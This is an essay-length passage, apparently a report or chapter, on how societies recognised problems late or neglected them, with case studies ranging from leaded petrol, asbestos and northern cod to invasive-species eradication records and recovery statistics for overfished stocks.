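In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and several public health experts warned against putting it into fuel. In 1924, five workers at a refinery laboratory in New Jersey died after exposure to the additive. In 1926 a government committee nevertheless found no good reason for a ban, though it called for more research. The industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades.

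In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried roughly a hundred times as much lead as their ancestors had. The US government began to cut the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution rules. Average blood lead in Americans fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Poorer countries took much longer. UNEP started a campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

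Lead in petrol doesn't multiply like a virus, and the air clears soon after drivers stop burning it. Refiners added lead to prevent engine knock, but they had other ways to do that. So it was never too late for a country to protect its future children by ending the use of leaded petrol.

Children already exposed to lead could be protected only for a limited time during childhood, because lead damages the developing brain and no treatment restores what is lost. McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children. The ban on leaded petrol solved the problem only for people born after it. Leaded petrol is also a poor example of harm caused by ignorance, since people gave clear warnings before most of the harm occurred.

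### The California condor

The California condor, a vulture, once ranged over much of western North America. Shooting, poison and lead from bullets in the carcasses it ate reduced its numbers for a century. The naturalist James Cooper called it a doomed bird in 1890. The US government listed it as endangered in 1967, when perhaps 50 or 60 remained, and by 1982 there were 22.

Biologists then disagreed about whether to capture the survivors. Some feared that condors would never breed in cages, and the National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, went to court to keep the last birds in the wild. The government won, and its biologists caught the last wild condor in 1987, which brought the captive flock to 27.

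A condor normally raises one chick every two years, far too slowly for a quick rescue. But if keepers take an egg, the female often lays another. Zoos hatched the first eggs in incubators and fed the chicks with puppets shaped like adult condors to keep them from growing attached to people. Releases began in 1992. There are now more than 500 condors, over half of them in the wild.

Within a few more years, it would probably have been too late to prevent extinction. The rescuers saved the species in time because it lives long, accepts captivity and lays replacement eggs, and because the survivors included enough males and females. By contrast, when biologists caught the last known dusky seaside sparrows in Florida around 1980, all of them were male, and the last one died in 1987.

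The condor's rescue is also incomplete. Lead poisoning is still the main cause of death in the wild, so biologists regularly recapture birds to test and treat them. All living condors descend from 14 birds, and some carry a gene for a fatal bone disease. In the terms used for infectious disease, the threats to the condor have been controlled rather than eradicated, and the species might decline again if the work stopped.

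### The year 2000 computer fault

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits. A program that read "00" as 1900 might calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. The American programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but large organisations took it seriously only in the 1990s. A common estimate of the worldwide cost of fixing it is $300 billion to $600 billion. Little went wrong when the year 2000 arrived.

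Either programmers repaired the fault in time, or it was never as dangerous as people feared. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and other countries that started late and spent little also had few problems, as did many small businesses that did nothing. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke.

The comparison between countries is less decisive than it looks, because countries that spent little often relied less on computers and were more likely to have new systems. They also benefited from work done elsewhere, since a company that corrected its software for American banks could sell the same version in Italy. Some errors still caused harm. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

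The repairs were probably worthwhile for banks, payrolls and other large systems that depended on dates, but much of the spending elsewhere was probably unnecessary. A better test than comparing countries would be to compare organisations that made repairs with similar organisations that had similar software and didn't.

This case also differs from the others because everyone knew the deadline to the second. A manager could count the months left, divide up the work and see whether it was on schedule. The case is therefore weak evidence about problems with unknown deadlines, even if the repairs did prevent a disaster.

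### Selection and luck

This section includes only cases that ended well or seemed to, so it can't show how often late recognition ends well. Suppose people recognise 100 problems late and solve only 10. A list of those 10 could look the same as a list of 10 successes from a world where people solve 90. To find the rate, one would have to choose cases before knowing how they turned out.

Success also changes how people remember a problem. Protecting the ozone layer looks simpler now that substitutes for CFCs exist. In the 1970s and 1980s, producers argued that good substitutes for many uses would be expensive or impossible to find. Some took only ordinary engineering to find once the companies had a reason to look. The availability of substitutes was therefore partly a result of people's efforts. The small number of producers better explains the success, because people could already have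 known it in 1974.

Luck played a part in several of the successes. The SARS virus happened to spread mostly from people who were visibly ill, and the last condors happened to include both sexes. These successes are therefore a poor guide to the next problem, which may not come with a similar advantage.

Governments could rely less on this kind of luck by paying for long-term records before they know what they will need them for. Farman could show that ozone had fallen only because scientists had measured it at Halley Bay since the 1950s. They had set up the station for an international research year, when they had no reason to worry about CFCs. In November 2026, the parties to the Montreal Protocol discussed adding monitoring stations in regions that have too few. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they made no decision because they couldn't agree on how the stations would operate in the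 host countries.

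## Problems that were not solved: recognised too late, or recognised and neglected

Failures are harder to interpret than successes. Once a frog species has died out or a worker has asbestos in his lungs, the result looks the same whether nobody knew of the danger or people knew and did nothing. But better detection would help only when nobody knew.

In his 2005 book *Collapse*, the geographer Jared Diamond listed four ways a society can fail to deal with a problem. People may fail to anticipate it, fail to perceive it once it arrives, fail to try to solve it, or try and not succeed. In the first two cases, they recognise the problem late. Diamond attributes the failure to try mainly to conflicts of interest, where a few people gain a lot from a harmful practice and everyone else loses a little.

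The table sorts six cases by the failure that seems to have mattered most. Several of them involved more than one.

| Case | First warning | Recognition | Main failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian chytrid fungus | 1989 | 1998 to 1999 | To perceive | Worldwide spread, many extinctions |
| HIV | 1981 | Early 1980s | To perceive | Worldwide spread, effective treatment from 1996 |
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1930 for lung scarring, 1955 to 1965 for cancers | To try | British ban in 1999 |
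| Antibiotic resistance | 1945 | 1950s in hospitals, 2015 by governments generally | To try hard enough | More than a million deaths a year |
| Nuclear weapons | 1944 to 1945 | 1945 | To succeed | Nine nuclear states |
| Northern cod | 1985 to 1986 | 1989 to 1990 | To perceive, then to try | Closed in 1992, reopened in 2024 |

### The amphibian chytrid fungus

In December 1996 the biologist Karen Lips returned to a protected forest in Central America where she had been studying frogs. The weather was perfect for frogs and the habitat was intact, but many of the animals she caught died in her hands. She recalls in *Witnessing extinction in real time* that she and her colleagues still had no idea what was killing the frogs. Biologists had known that something was wrong since at least 1989, when researchers from several continents discussed disappearing frogs at a congress.

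The cause was a microscopic chytrid fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*. Researchers linked it to the deaths in 1998 and formally described it in 1999. According to *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infection in amphibians predates first known epizootic in Costa Rica*, it thickens an amphibian's skin and upsets the body's balance of water and salts, which can stop the heart. The same paper reports that the fungus was in Costa Rica before the first known outbreak there. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that researchers have found it in 93 of the 134 countries where they have looked.

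In *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (2019), Scheele and colleagues concluded that a fungal disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, about 6% of known species. They presumed 90 of them extinct. Only 12% of the 501 showed signs of recovery, and 39% were still declining. The declines peaked in the 1980s, at least eight years before anyone identified the fungus.

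Other biologists dispute the count. Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity"*, called the data and methods behind the 501 figure deficient and said that nobody yet knew which species the disease had affected, or how many. Heard, Smith and Ripp (2011) had raised a similar doubt in *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, which found that researchers had confirmed the disease in only 14% of the threatened or extinct species that the Red List described as at risk from it. Scheele and colleagues (2020) stood by their figure in *Response to Comment on Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss*, replying that their critics had considered too little of the evidence.

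The critics have a fair point about precision, because many of the species declined before anyone could test for the fungus, and Scheele and colleagues had to rely partly on indirect evidence. The dispute is thus a result of late recognition. But it concerns the number of species, and both sides accept that the disease is a serious threat to amphibians.

By 1998 it was too late to contain the fungus worldwide, but the case of a related fungus gives some reason to think that earlier recognition would have helped. In 2013 researchers identified a second chytrid that was killing fire salamanders in the Netherlands, and in January 2016 the United States restricted imports of 201 salamander species to keep it out. A survey of about 11,000 wild North American amphibians in the following years found no infections. Nobody can prove that the restrictions kept the fungus out, but they show how quickly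 a government can act when it learns of such a fungus before it arrives.

### HIV before 1981

In June 1981, American doctors reported a rare pneumonia in five young men in Los Angeles. These were the first recognised cases of AIDS, but HIV had been spreading among people for at least fifty years. *Aspects on the history of transmission and favor of distribution of viruses* cites genetic estimates that the main type, HIV-1, had entered humans in Africa by about 1890 to 1930. By 1950 it was probably centred in Kinshasa, according to *Enhanced Heterosexual Transmission Hypothesis for the Origin of Pandemic HIV-1*. The oldest known samples, taken there in 1959 and 1960, differed so much from each other that the virus must already have been evolving in people for decades.

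People with HIV usually stay well for about ten years without treatment, so the number of AIDS patients reflects infections from years earlier. This delay hid the early spread of the virus. Tests of stored blood later showed that in one group of gay and bisexual men in San Francisco, about 5% were infected in 1978, before doctors knew of the disease, and about two-thirds by 1984.

Even a much earlier warning would probably not have allowed anyone to contain HIV. In 1960 scientists had never found a retrovirus, the family HIV belongs to, in humans. They had no test for HIV and no drug against it, and isolating the sick would have achieved little because the virus spreads long before symptoms appear. Developing a response may have required more time than was available from the start, which would have made containment impossible no matter when people recognised the problem.

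Doctors had no way to suppress HIV in 1981, but from 1996 they could do so by combining several drugs. The drugs control the virus but don't eradicate it. A patient who starts treatment early can now expect a nearly normal lifespan, and someone whose virus stays suppressed doesn't pass it on through sex. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS, estimated that about 41 million people were living with HIV in 2024 and that more than three-quarters of them were on treatment. About 630,000 people died of AIDS-related illnesses that year, compared with more than 2 million in 2004.

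Some AIDS deaths since 1996 were due to neglect. South Africa's government questioned whether HIV caused AIDS and delayed giving out drugs it could have provided. Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported on the dust in asbestos works. According to the profile *Lucy Streatfield* (2018), which uses her married name, she wrote of "easily demonstrated dangers to the health of the workers" and described sharp, glass-like particles that a medical inspector had seen under a microscope.

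Her report was a warning, but it did not show how large the problem was. According to the chronology in the National Academies' *Asbestiform Fibers* (1984), the early evidence was weak because sick workers left the industry and nobody had counted deaths. Tweedale and Hansen, in *Protecting the workers*, write that medical knowledge and the industry both grew in the 1920s. Then the discovery of severe lung scarring in one asbestos worker led the government to examine several hundred others. Merewether and Price (1930), in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression*, found scarring in about a quarter of them, and in about four-fifths of those who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more.

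British officials had now recognised that asbestos could scar the lungs, and knew a remedy. In a letter introducing the report, the chief inspector of factories wrote that the non-textile part of the industry could install exhaust ventilation without serious difficulty, though textile factories would need to experiment first. Rules followed in 1931, but they covered only some processes. Historians broadly agree that regulation came long after people understood the hazards, according to *Too little, too late*. Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, admitted in 1934 that opportunities to discover and prevent asbestos disease "were badly missed" (quoted by Gee and Greenberg in *Asbestos*).

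Doctors reported lung cancers in asbestos workers in the mid-1930s, but the link was not generally accepted until 1955, according to The Independent. The link with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, took about 25 years to be accepted, from the early 1940s to the mid-1960s. Britain's 1969 rules still aimed only to prevent lung scarring, and officials based their safety limits on a single study by the manufacturer Turner & Newall. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999. In 2024 the United States banned the last type still in use there, but other countries still mine more than a million tonnes of asbestos a year.

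Asbestos companies had more to lose than the makers of CFCs. DuPont could expect to sell the substitutes for its own product, but Turner & Newall owned asbestos mines, which a ban would make worthless. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, also typically develops 30 to 50 years after exposure, so managers who cut costs in 1960 had usually retired by the time their workers fell ill.

For people exposed to asbestos, understanding can come too late even before they fall ill, because doctors can't remove the fibres from their lungs. Gee and Greenberg describe a surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 after breathing dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under the London hospital where he worked. More than 2,000 people a year still die of mesothelioma in Britain, mostly because of asbestos they breathed in before the bans.

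### Antibiotic resistance

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture in December 1945 that microbes could become resistant to the drug if people exposed them to doses too small to kill them. Penicillin had only just become available to the public. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria first, and any resistant ones survive to multiply. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from about one in seven in 1946 to more than half in 1948.

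*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, which covers 204 countries and territories, estimates that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021. These people would have survived if drugs had worked against their infections. Another 3.57 million people died with resistant infections but might have died even if the drugs had worked. On current trends, resistance would cause 1.91 million deaths a year by 2050, and more than 39 million in total from 2025 to 2050. These estimates are modelled, and data are sparse for many poor countries. Other researchers criticised an earlier British review's projection of 10 million deaths a year by 2050.

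The history of antibiotic resistance is less bleak than the forecast. The University of Oxford's *Antibiotic resistance has claimed at least one million lives each year* (2024) reports a million or more deaths every year since 1990, but the annual number barely rose in that time, while the world's population grew by almost half. Deaths fell by more than half among children under five, largely because vaccines and clean water prevented infections, but rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over.

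Doctors and governments know several remedies that work. English hospitals cut bloodstream infections with MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus, by about 80% in seven years after the government set targets and hospitals improved hygiene. The *Global burden* forecasts suggest that better care and access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. That total must include many deaths that resistance alone would not have caused. New drugs against one important group of bacteria could prevent 11 million deaths.

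Governments have not fully used these remedies. WHO members adopted a global plan in 2015, but countries have funded and carried out their national plans unevenly. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* notes that 48% of countries sent no data to the WHO's monitoring system in 2023. The incentives resemble those in Barrett and Dannenberg's poker-chip game. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic just in case may help her patient, while the harm from added resistance is spread across everyone else. Drug companies also earn little from a new antibiotic if doctors sensibly keep it in reserve.

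Still, drug resistance has no single point after which it is too late to act. A drug may stop working against a particular microbe, but people can develop another drug or prevent the infection. This fits Rittel and Webber's view that societies have to "re-solve" some problems repeatedly.

### Nuclear weapons

By August 1945 the world knew what an atomic bomb could do, and several of the scientists who built it had already warned of an arms race. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, so that no country could build a bomb without first visibly seizing a facility.

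Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. It added punishments for countries that broke the rules, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then agree on controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

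Each side feared that if it made its concession first, the other would cheat. Stalin was already building a bomb and might well have rejected a gentler plan, though some historians blame Baruch's terms for the failure. In Diamond's terms, governments tried to solve the problem but did not succeed, since they recognised the danger, designed a remedy and negotiated for months.

Governments did better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Nine countries have them now. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear power, and the nuclear states promise to negotiate disarmament. South Africa built six bombs and later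 dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, and he may have been too pessimistic about how many countries wanted a bomb, so his figures don't measure what the treaty achieved. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also reduced their need for one. Nuclear weapons, a common analogy for AI, also require enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and to hide. The treaty probably helped, but it didn't stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The nuclear states still have about 12,000 warheads.

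### Northern cod

The northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, about three times the average of the 1950s, and fell to 138,500 tonnes by 1978. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977 and expected the stock to recover under its management.

Government scientists overestimated the recovery, partly because they relied on how much cod the offshore trawlers caught per hour. Cod gather in dense shoals, and the crews were getting better at finding them. If half the fish die and the rest crowd into half the area, a crew that knows where to go will catch as many per hour as before. Fishers in small boats near the shore had to wait for the cod to come to them, and their summer catches were very poor. Jake Rice, then a government cod scientist, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that the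 first warnings appeared in the 1985 and 1986 assessments, but nobody could explain them (*Northern cod quota controversy*).

In 1989, revised calculations showed that Canada's northern cod quota would have to fall to about 125,000 tonnes to meet the government's own target. Ministers feared that such a large cut would close fish plants in towns with little other work, so they set the quota at 235,000 tonnes for 1989 and 197,000 for 1990. On 2 July 1992 the government closed the commercial fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. It planned to reopen the fishery after two years but kept it closed for 32.

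By 1990, Rice said, scientists were more certain of the decline but were still arguing about its cause. They had considered foreign fleets, seals and unreported catches. But managers didn't need to settle the argument before cutting the quota, since taking fewer fish would have helped whichever of these was the cause.

But a deep cut in 1989 might not have prevented the collapse. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that deaths from causes other than fishing rose so sharply in the early 1990s that, at the peak rate, only about 8% of adult cod would have survived a year. The water was extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. Smaller catches would have left more cod alive to face these conditions, but perhaps not enough. So the collapse was partly a case of late recognition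 and partly one of neglect, but nobody can now establish how much each contributed.

The stock is growing again. At the start of 2026 it had an estimated 542,000 tonnes of spawning fish, up from 338,000 two years earlier, and government scientists gave a 70% chance that it was in the "healthy zone". The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, which it raised to 38,000 in 2025. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced an increase to 59,000 tonnes.

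The conservation group Oceana Canada objects that the government has made the recovery look better by lowering its benchmarks. In 2023, scientists replaced the old minimum, which was based on the stock's size in the 1980s, with a lower one. Rice defends a lower benchmark, arguing that colder water and other changes had made the old target unattainable. Oceana and Rice could both be right. The government acknowledges in its own assessment that the stock's official status has improved more than the amount of fish alone would justify. Rice puts the old stock at over 1.1 million tonnes, about twice the present estimate.

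In *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026), Oceana Canada calculates that the total catch, including foreign fleets and the food fishery, will exceed 65,000 tonnes. The government assessment projects that catching 64,301 tonnes a year would bring a 44% chance that the stock shrinks by 2029, compared with 21% without fishing, but only a 5% chance that it falls back into the "critical zone". That risk is defensible if managers cut the quota promptly when survey results are poor, which they failed to do in 1989. Cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence show that recovery isn't guaranteed. That stock has been in the critical zone since 1990, and in 2025 it was at only 30% of its minimum benchmark, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Status Update of Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) in the Northern Gulf* (2026).

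### Easter Island and the ancient genomes

The best-known example in *Collapse* is Easter Island, or Rapa Nui. Polynesians settled it by about 1250 and carved its giant statues. In the account Diamond popularised, a population of possibly 15,000 or more cut down the island's forest, ran short of food and fell into war, and most of them died in the 1600s. He asked what the islander who cut down the last palm tree was thinking. Europeans who visited in the 1700s estimated the population at 1,500 to 3,000.

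Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, tested whether the population had crashed. They sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains collectors had taken to Paris. These islanders had probably been born before slave raids and smallpox devastated the island in the 1860s. When a population shrinks to a few people, their descendants share more of their ancestry, which leaves a pattern in how genetic variants occur together. The researchers used that pattern to estimate how the population's size had changed over about 100 generations.

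They found that the population was lowest around the time of settlement and grew steadily afterwards. They then simulated genomes for many possible histories, some with a second crash in the 1600s, and ran the same analysis on them. The real genomes best matched the simulations without a second crash, and were inconsistent with any history in which a second crash cut the population by half or more.

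This is strong evidence against the collapse Diamond described, in which 80% to 90% of the people died, but a smaller decline is still possible. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues point out that the genomes also provide no evidence about what happened to the forest. The trees did disappear. People felled them, and rats that came with the settlers probably helped to destroy them. Without wood for large canoes, the islanders gave up long voyages. They failed to save the forest but apparently adapted to living without it. The population collapsed in the 1860s, when Peruvian raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders and smallpox followed, leaving about 110 people.

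Diamond's four kinds of failure still describe the cod and asbestos cases well, and they don't depend on Easter Island. But Easter Island, his most famous example, now gives little support to the idea that societies must collapse if they destroy a vital resource.

### Whether understanding was enough

Asbestos is the clearest counterexample to the simple claim that people solve the problems they understand in time. By the mid-1960s British officials knew the cause of the problem, had good evidence of its scale and could have estimated the cost of fixing it. They still took more than thirty years to ban asbestos completely. Deutsch could reply that the officials didn't know how to overcome the industry's opposition, but, as with the coastal town's sea wall, that reply would leave the claim with no possible counterexample.

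More knowledge did help. Each British restriction followed new medical evidence, and the response to the fungus that kills salamanders was quick because biologists already knew what its relative had done to frogs. Knowledge seems to lead to action sooner when the people who must change have little to lose. Restricting salamander imports hurt a small part of the pet trade, while an earlier asbestos ban or a deep cut in the cod quota would have put thousands of people out of work. This pattern comes from only a handful of cases, but it suggests that compensating the people who would lose out may sometimes speed up a response more than further research would.

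People can also recognise a problem in time but neglect it until it is too late to solve. Builders went on installing asbestos for decades after officials knew it was deadly, and much of it is still in British schools and hospitals. A ban in 1965 would have prevented most of that, but Britain didn't ban asbestos until 1999, so owners now have to manage it safely or pay specialists to remove it.

Hindsight makes some of the delays look less excusable than they were. An official who read Deane's report in 1898 couldn't know that it would prove more important than the other warnings he received. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected histories of hazards like asbestos, and the agency later also examined false alarms. Uncertainty may excuse the government for doing little in 1898, but it is a much weaker excuse after 1930, by which time the government's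 own inspectors had found scarred lungs in most of the longest-serving workers.

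## What comparisons across many cases show

Measuring how often people solve a problem they recognise late requires records of failures as well as successes. Agencies that fight invasive species keep such records, many of which include how far each species had spread.

### Weeds in California

The California Department of Food and Agriculture tries to eradicate certain harmful foreign plants wherever its staff find them. In a chapter of *Turning the Tide*, edited by Veitch and Clout (2002), Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn analysed 53 infestations of 18 species that the department targeted between 1972 and 2000. Staff counted a plant as eradicated from a site after finding none there for three years in a row.

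| Area at the start | Infestations | Eradicated | Average work if eradicated | Average work if still continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 15 | 13 (87%) | 63 hours | 174 hours |
| 0.1 to 1 | 7 | 3 (43%) | 180 hours | 277 hours |
| 1.1 to 100 | 14 | 5 (36%) | 1,496 hours | 1,577 hours |
| 101 to 1,000 | 13 | 3 (23%) | 1,845 hours | 17,194 hours |
| Over 1,000 | 4 | 0 | None eradicated | 42,751 hours |

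An hour of work cost about $96, including transport, herbicide and equipment. At that rate, eradicating one of the smallest infestations cost about $6,000 on average. The department had spent about $4.1 million on each of the four largest and had eradicated none of them.

Success becomes less likely as the area grows, as one would expect if crews can clear only so much land. The decline looks gradual, but the table gives the areas over which the plants were scattered. In each of the three successes above 100 hectares, workers had to treat less than one hectare. The records therefore include no eradication of a plant that filled more than 100 hectares.

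In every size class, the unfinished campaigns had used more labour on average than the successful ones, so greater effort doesn't explain the successes. Rejmánek and Pitcairn conclude that early detection can determine whether an agency can eradicate an infestation or has to pay to control it indefinitely. But some of the unfinished campaigns may have succeeded later. Large infestations aren't always hopeless, either. In Australia, workers had almost eradicated the weed kochia from 3,277 hectares after eight years and 15,536 hours of work, fewer hours than the Californians had worked on a typical unfinished campaign against an infestation of 101 to 1,000 hectares.

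A small infestation can also survive. In *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes*, Valliere, Parra and Algiers (2026) revisited 279 infestations that staff had treated over nearly twenty years in a national recreation area near Los Angeles. Only 23% were gone, although 86% had shrunk. Larger and denser infestations were again less likely to disappear, as were those on steep slopes. But the average infestation covered only half a hectare and had received about 25 hours of work, well under half of what the state department spent on the smallest infestations it eradicated. More labour and more frequent treatment brought larger reductions, so many infestations probably survived because the park had too few workers for so many sites.

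### Speed, size and preparation

Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, examined 136 campaigns from 26 countries against invasive invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. About half succeeded. They tested four common explanations for success: a quick reaction, a small outbreak, good preparation and an island location. Only the size of the outbreak made a clear difference. Local campaigns succeeded most often, though 32% of national ones succeeded.

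Slow campaigns did no worse than quick ones, but this is weak evidence against the claim that understanding can come too late. The authorities had started within a year in 74% of cases, which left few slow campaigns to compare. Often nobody knew when the pest had arrived, and in those cases the researchers measured the delay from its first sighting. If a beetle spread unseen for ten years and the authorities responded within a month of sighting it, the campaign would count as quick.

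Campaigns with a plan ready for the particular species did no better than those where officials had to look for information after it arrived. This bears on the claim that humanity can solve a problem once it understands it. Pluess and colleagues suggest that having a plan was too coarse a measure of preparation, because a plan helps only if people carry it out.

The same group reached a different result about speed with a larger sample. In *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012) used software that repeatedly splits campaigns by the factor that best separates successes from failures, which can reveal factors that matter only in some circumstances. Among 173 campaigns, the success rate was 67% for outbreaks covering less than 4,905 hectares and 33% for larger ones. For the larger outbreaks, 47% of campaigns that started within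 11 months succeeded, compared with 15% of those that started later. A further analysis found that campaigns generally did better if they began within about four years, and that poor preparation reduced the chance of success.

So the evidence on speed is mixed, and the exact figures deserve little weight. The researchers had no area for 73 of the campaigns, and the software selected 4,905 hectares because that figure fitted the rest. The method correctly predicted about two-thirds of the outcomes when tested on campaigns it hadn't used, compared with half for a coin toss.

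### Mammals on islands

Invasions can usually be reversed only when they are small and recent, but rats, goats and cats on islands are the main exception. In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022) compiled 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates, nearly all mammals, from 998 islands since 1872. Of the completed attempts, excluding those where the animals later reinvaded, 88% succeeded.

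Many of these invasions were old. Ships brought rats to South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, around two centuries before helicopters dropped poisoned bait over more than 1,000 square kilometres of the island. Inspectors found no rats there in 2018. Eradication was still possible after the delay because the rats had long since filled the habitable land and could spread no further.

Meanwhile, the methods improved. Spatz and colleagues report that conservationists developed poisons for rodents in the 1970s and began spreading them from the air in the 1990s. In New Zealand, the area of the largest island from which people were clearing Norway rats increased more than a thousandfold in about forty years, to 11,000 hectares. Deutsch would predict this, because when a problem has stopped growing, people have time to learn how to solve it, however late they begin.

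People can succeed in eradicating an invasive species but act too late to prevent permanent damage. Removing rats from an island, for example, doesn't bring back a bird they have already driven to extinction.

Being on an island makes eradication easier, but much less so for plants. In the Galápagos, only 4 of 30 plant eradication projects succeeded, according to figures that Pluess and colleagues cite. Bait can reach every rat on an island within weeks because rats have to eat, but seeds can lie in the soil for years after workers have pulled up every visible plant. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* lists long-lived seeds and the extent of an infestation among the most commonly cited predictors of whether eradication will work. Bitterweed occupied just over 50 hectares in Queensland when people found it in 1953, and eradicating it took 39 years.

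Veitch and Clout list the usual conditions for eradication, including putting the whole population at risk, removing individuals faster than they reproduce and preventing reinvasion. Dormant seeds make the first condition hard to meet, even on a small site.

### Campaigns that nobody attempts

All these success rates leave out invasions that officials judged hopeless. In a hypothetical set of 100 infestations, 50 are easy, with an 80% chance of success, and 50 are hard, with a 5% chance. An agency that tackled all the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones would succeed in about two-thirds of its campaigns. If it tackled all 100, it would succeed in about 43%. The 88% success rate for islands has the same weakness. By an older count cited in *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions*, 78% of successful rodent eradications took place on islands smaller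 than 100 hectares.

Selection can also make typical large infestations look easier to eradicate in the records than they are. Officials have more reason to attempt a large infestation if it looks unusually easy, perhaps because the plants are sparse, as they were in California's three largest successes. On the other hand, the two studies by Pluess and her colleagues counted campaigns still running at the end of 2009 as failures, which understates the success of large campaigns that simply needed longer.

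Some recorded successes may also be false. According to *Invasive species eradication*, managers often declare success by a rule of thumb, such as, for animals, two years without a sighting. If a few individuals survive unseen, the species can spread again after the search ends.

The size of an infestation is also an imperfect measure of how late people discovered it. A weed that starts on 0.01 hectares and doubles every year covers about 10 hectares after ten years, while one that doubles every five years covers 0.04 hectares. If people discover both after ten years, they are equally late, but the second is still in the easiest class. The California table therefore shows what happens when an infestation is large at the start of a campaign. To find out how much of that size was due to delay, researchers would need to know when each plant arrived and how fast it spread, and this information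 is often unavailable.

### Overfished stocks

Fisheries provide a more direct measure of delay, because scientists can often estimate how long a stock was overfished and how far it fell. In *Resilience and recovery of overexploited marine populations*, Neubauer, Jensen and colleagues (2013) compared about 150 overfished stocks around the world. They found that many could recover within about ten years if managers cut fishing quickly and deeply. Moderate overfishing hadn't weakened the stocks' ability to recover and, if anything, seemed to have strengthened it, possibly because the remaining fish competed less for food.

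Long and intense overfishing delayed recovery, especially in stocks that had collapsed, and made the time to recovery much harder to predict. That uncertainty matters to people who depend on a fishery, because a town can plan more easily for five years without cod than for somewhere between five and forty.

Part of the delay comes from how far the stock has to regrow. A stock that grows by 20% a year needs about 5 years to reach its target size from 40% of it, but more than 16 years from 5%. If boats keep catching enough to halve the growth rate, those times become about 10 and 31 years. Real stocks grow more slowly as they approach their natural limit, and a badly depleted one may also face new predators or lose its food supply, as the northern cod did when the capelin collapsed.

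Jeffrey Hutchings's earlier comparison, *Collapse and recovery of marine fishes* (2000), was gloomier. He examined 90 stocks and found that many had recovered little, if at all, as much as 15 years after losing 45% to 99% of their breeding fish. Herring and related species were a possible exception, perhaps because they mature early. But Hutchings measured recovery whether or not people had stopped overfishing. Neubauer and colleagues, including Hutchings, tried to separate the effects of continued fishing from those of past damage. Both matter, so a stock that hasn't recovered may still be able to.

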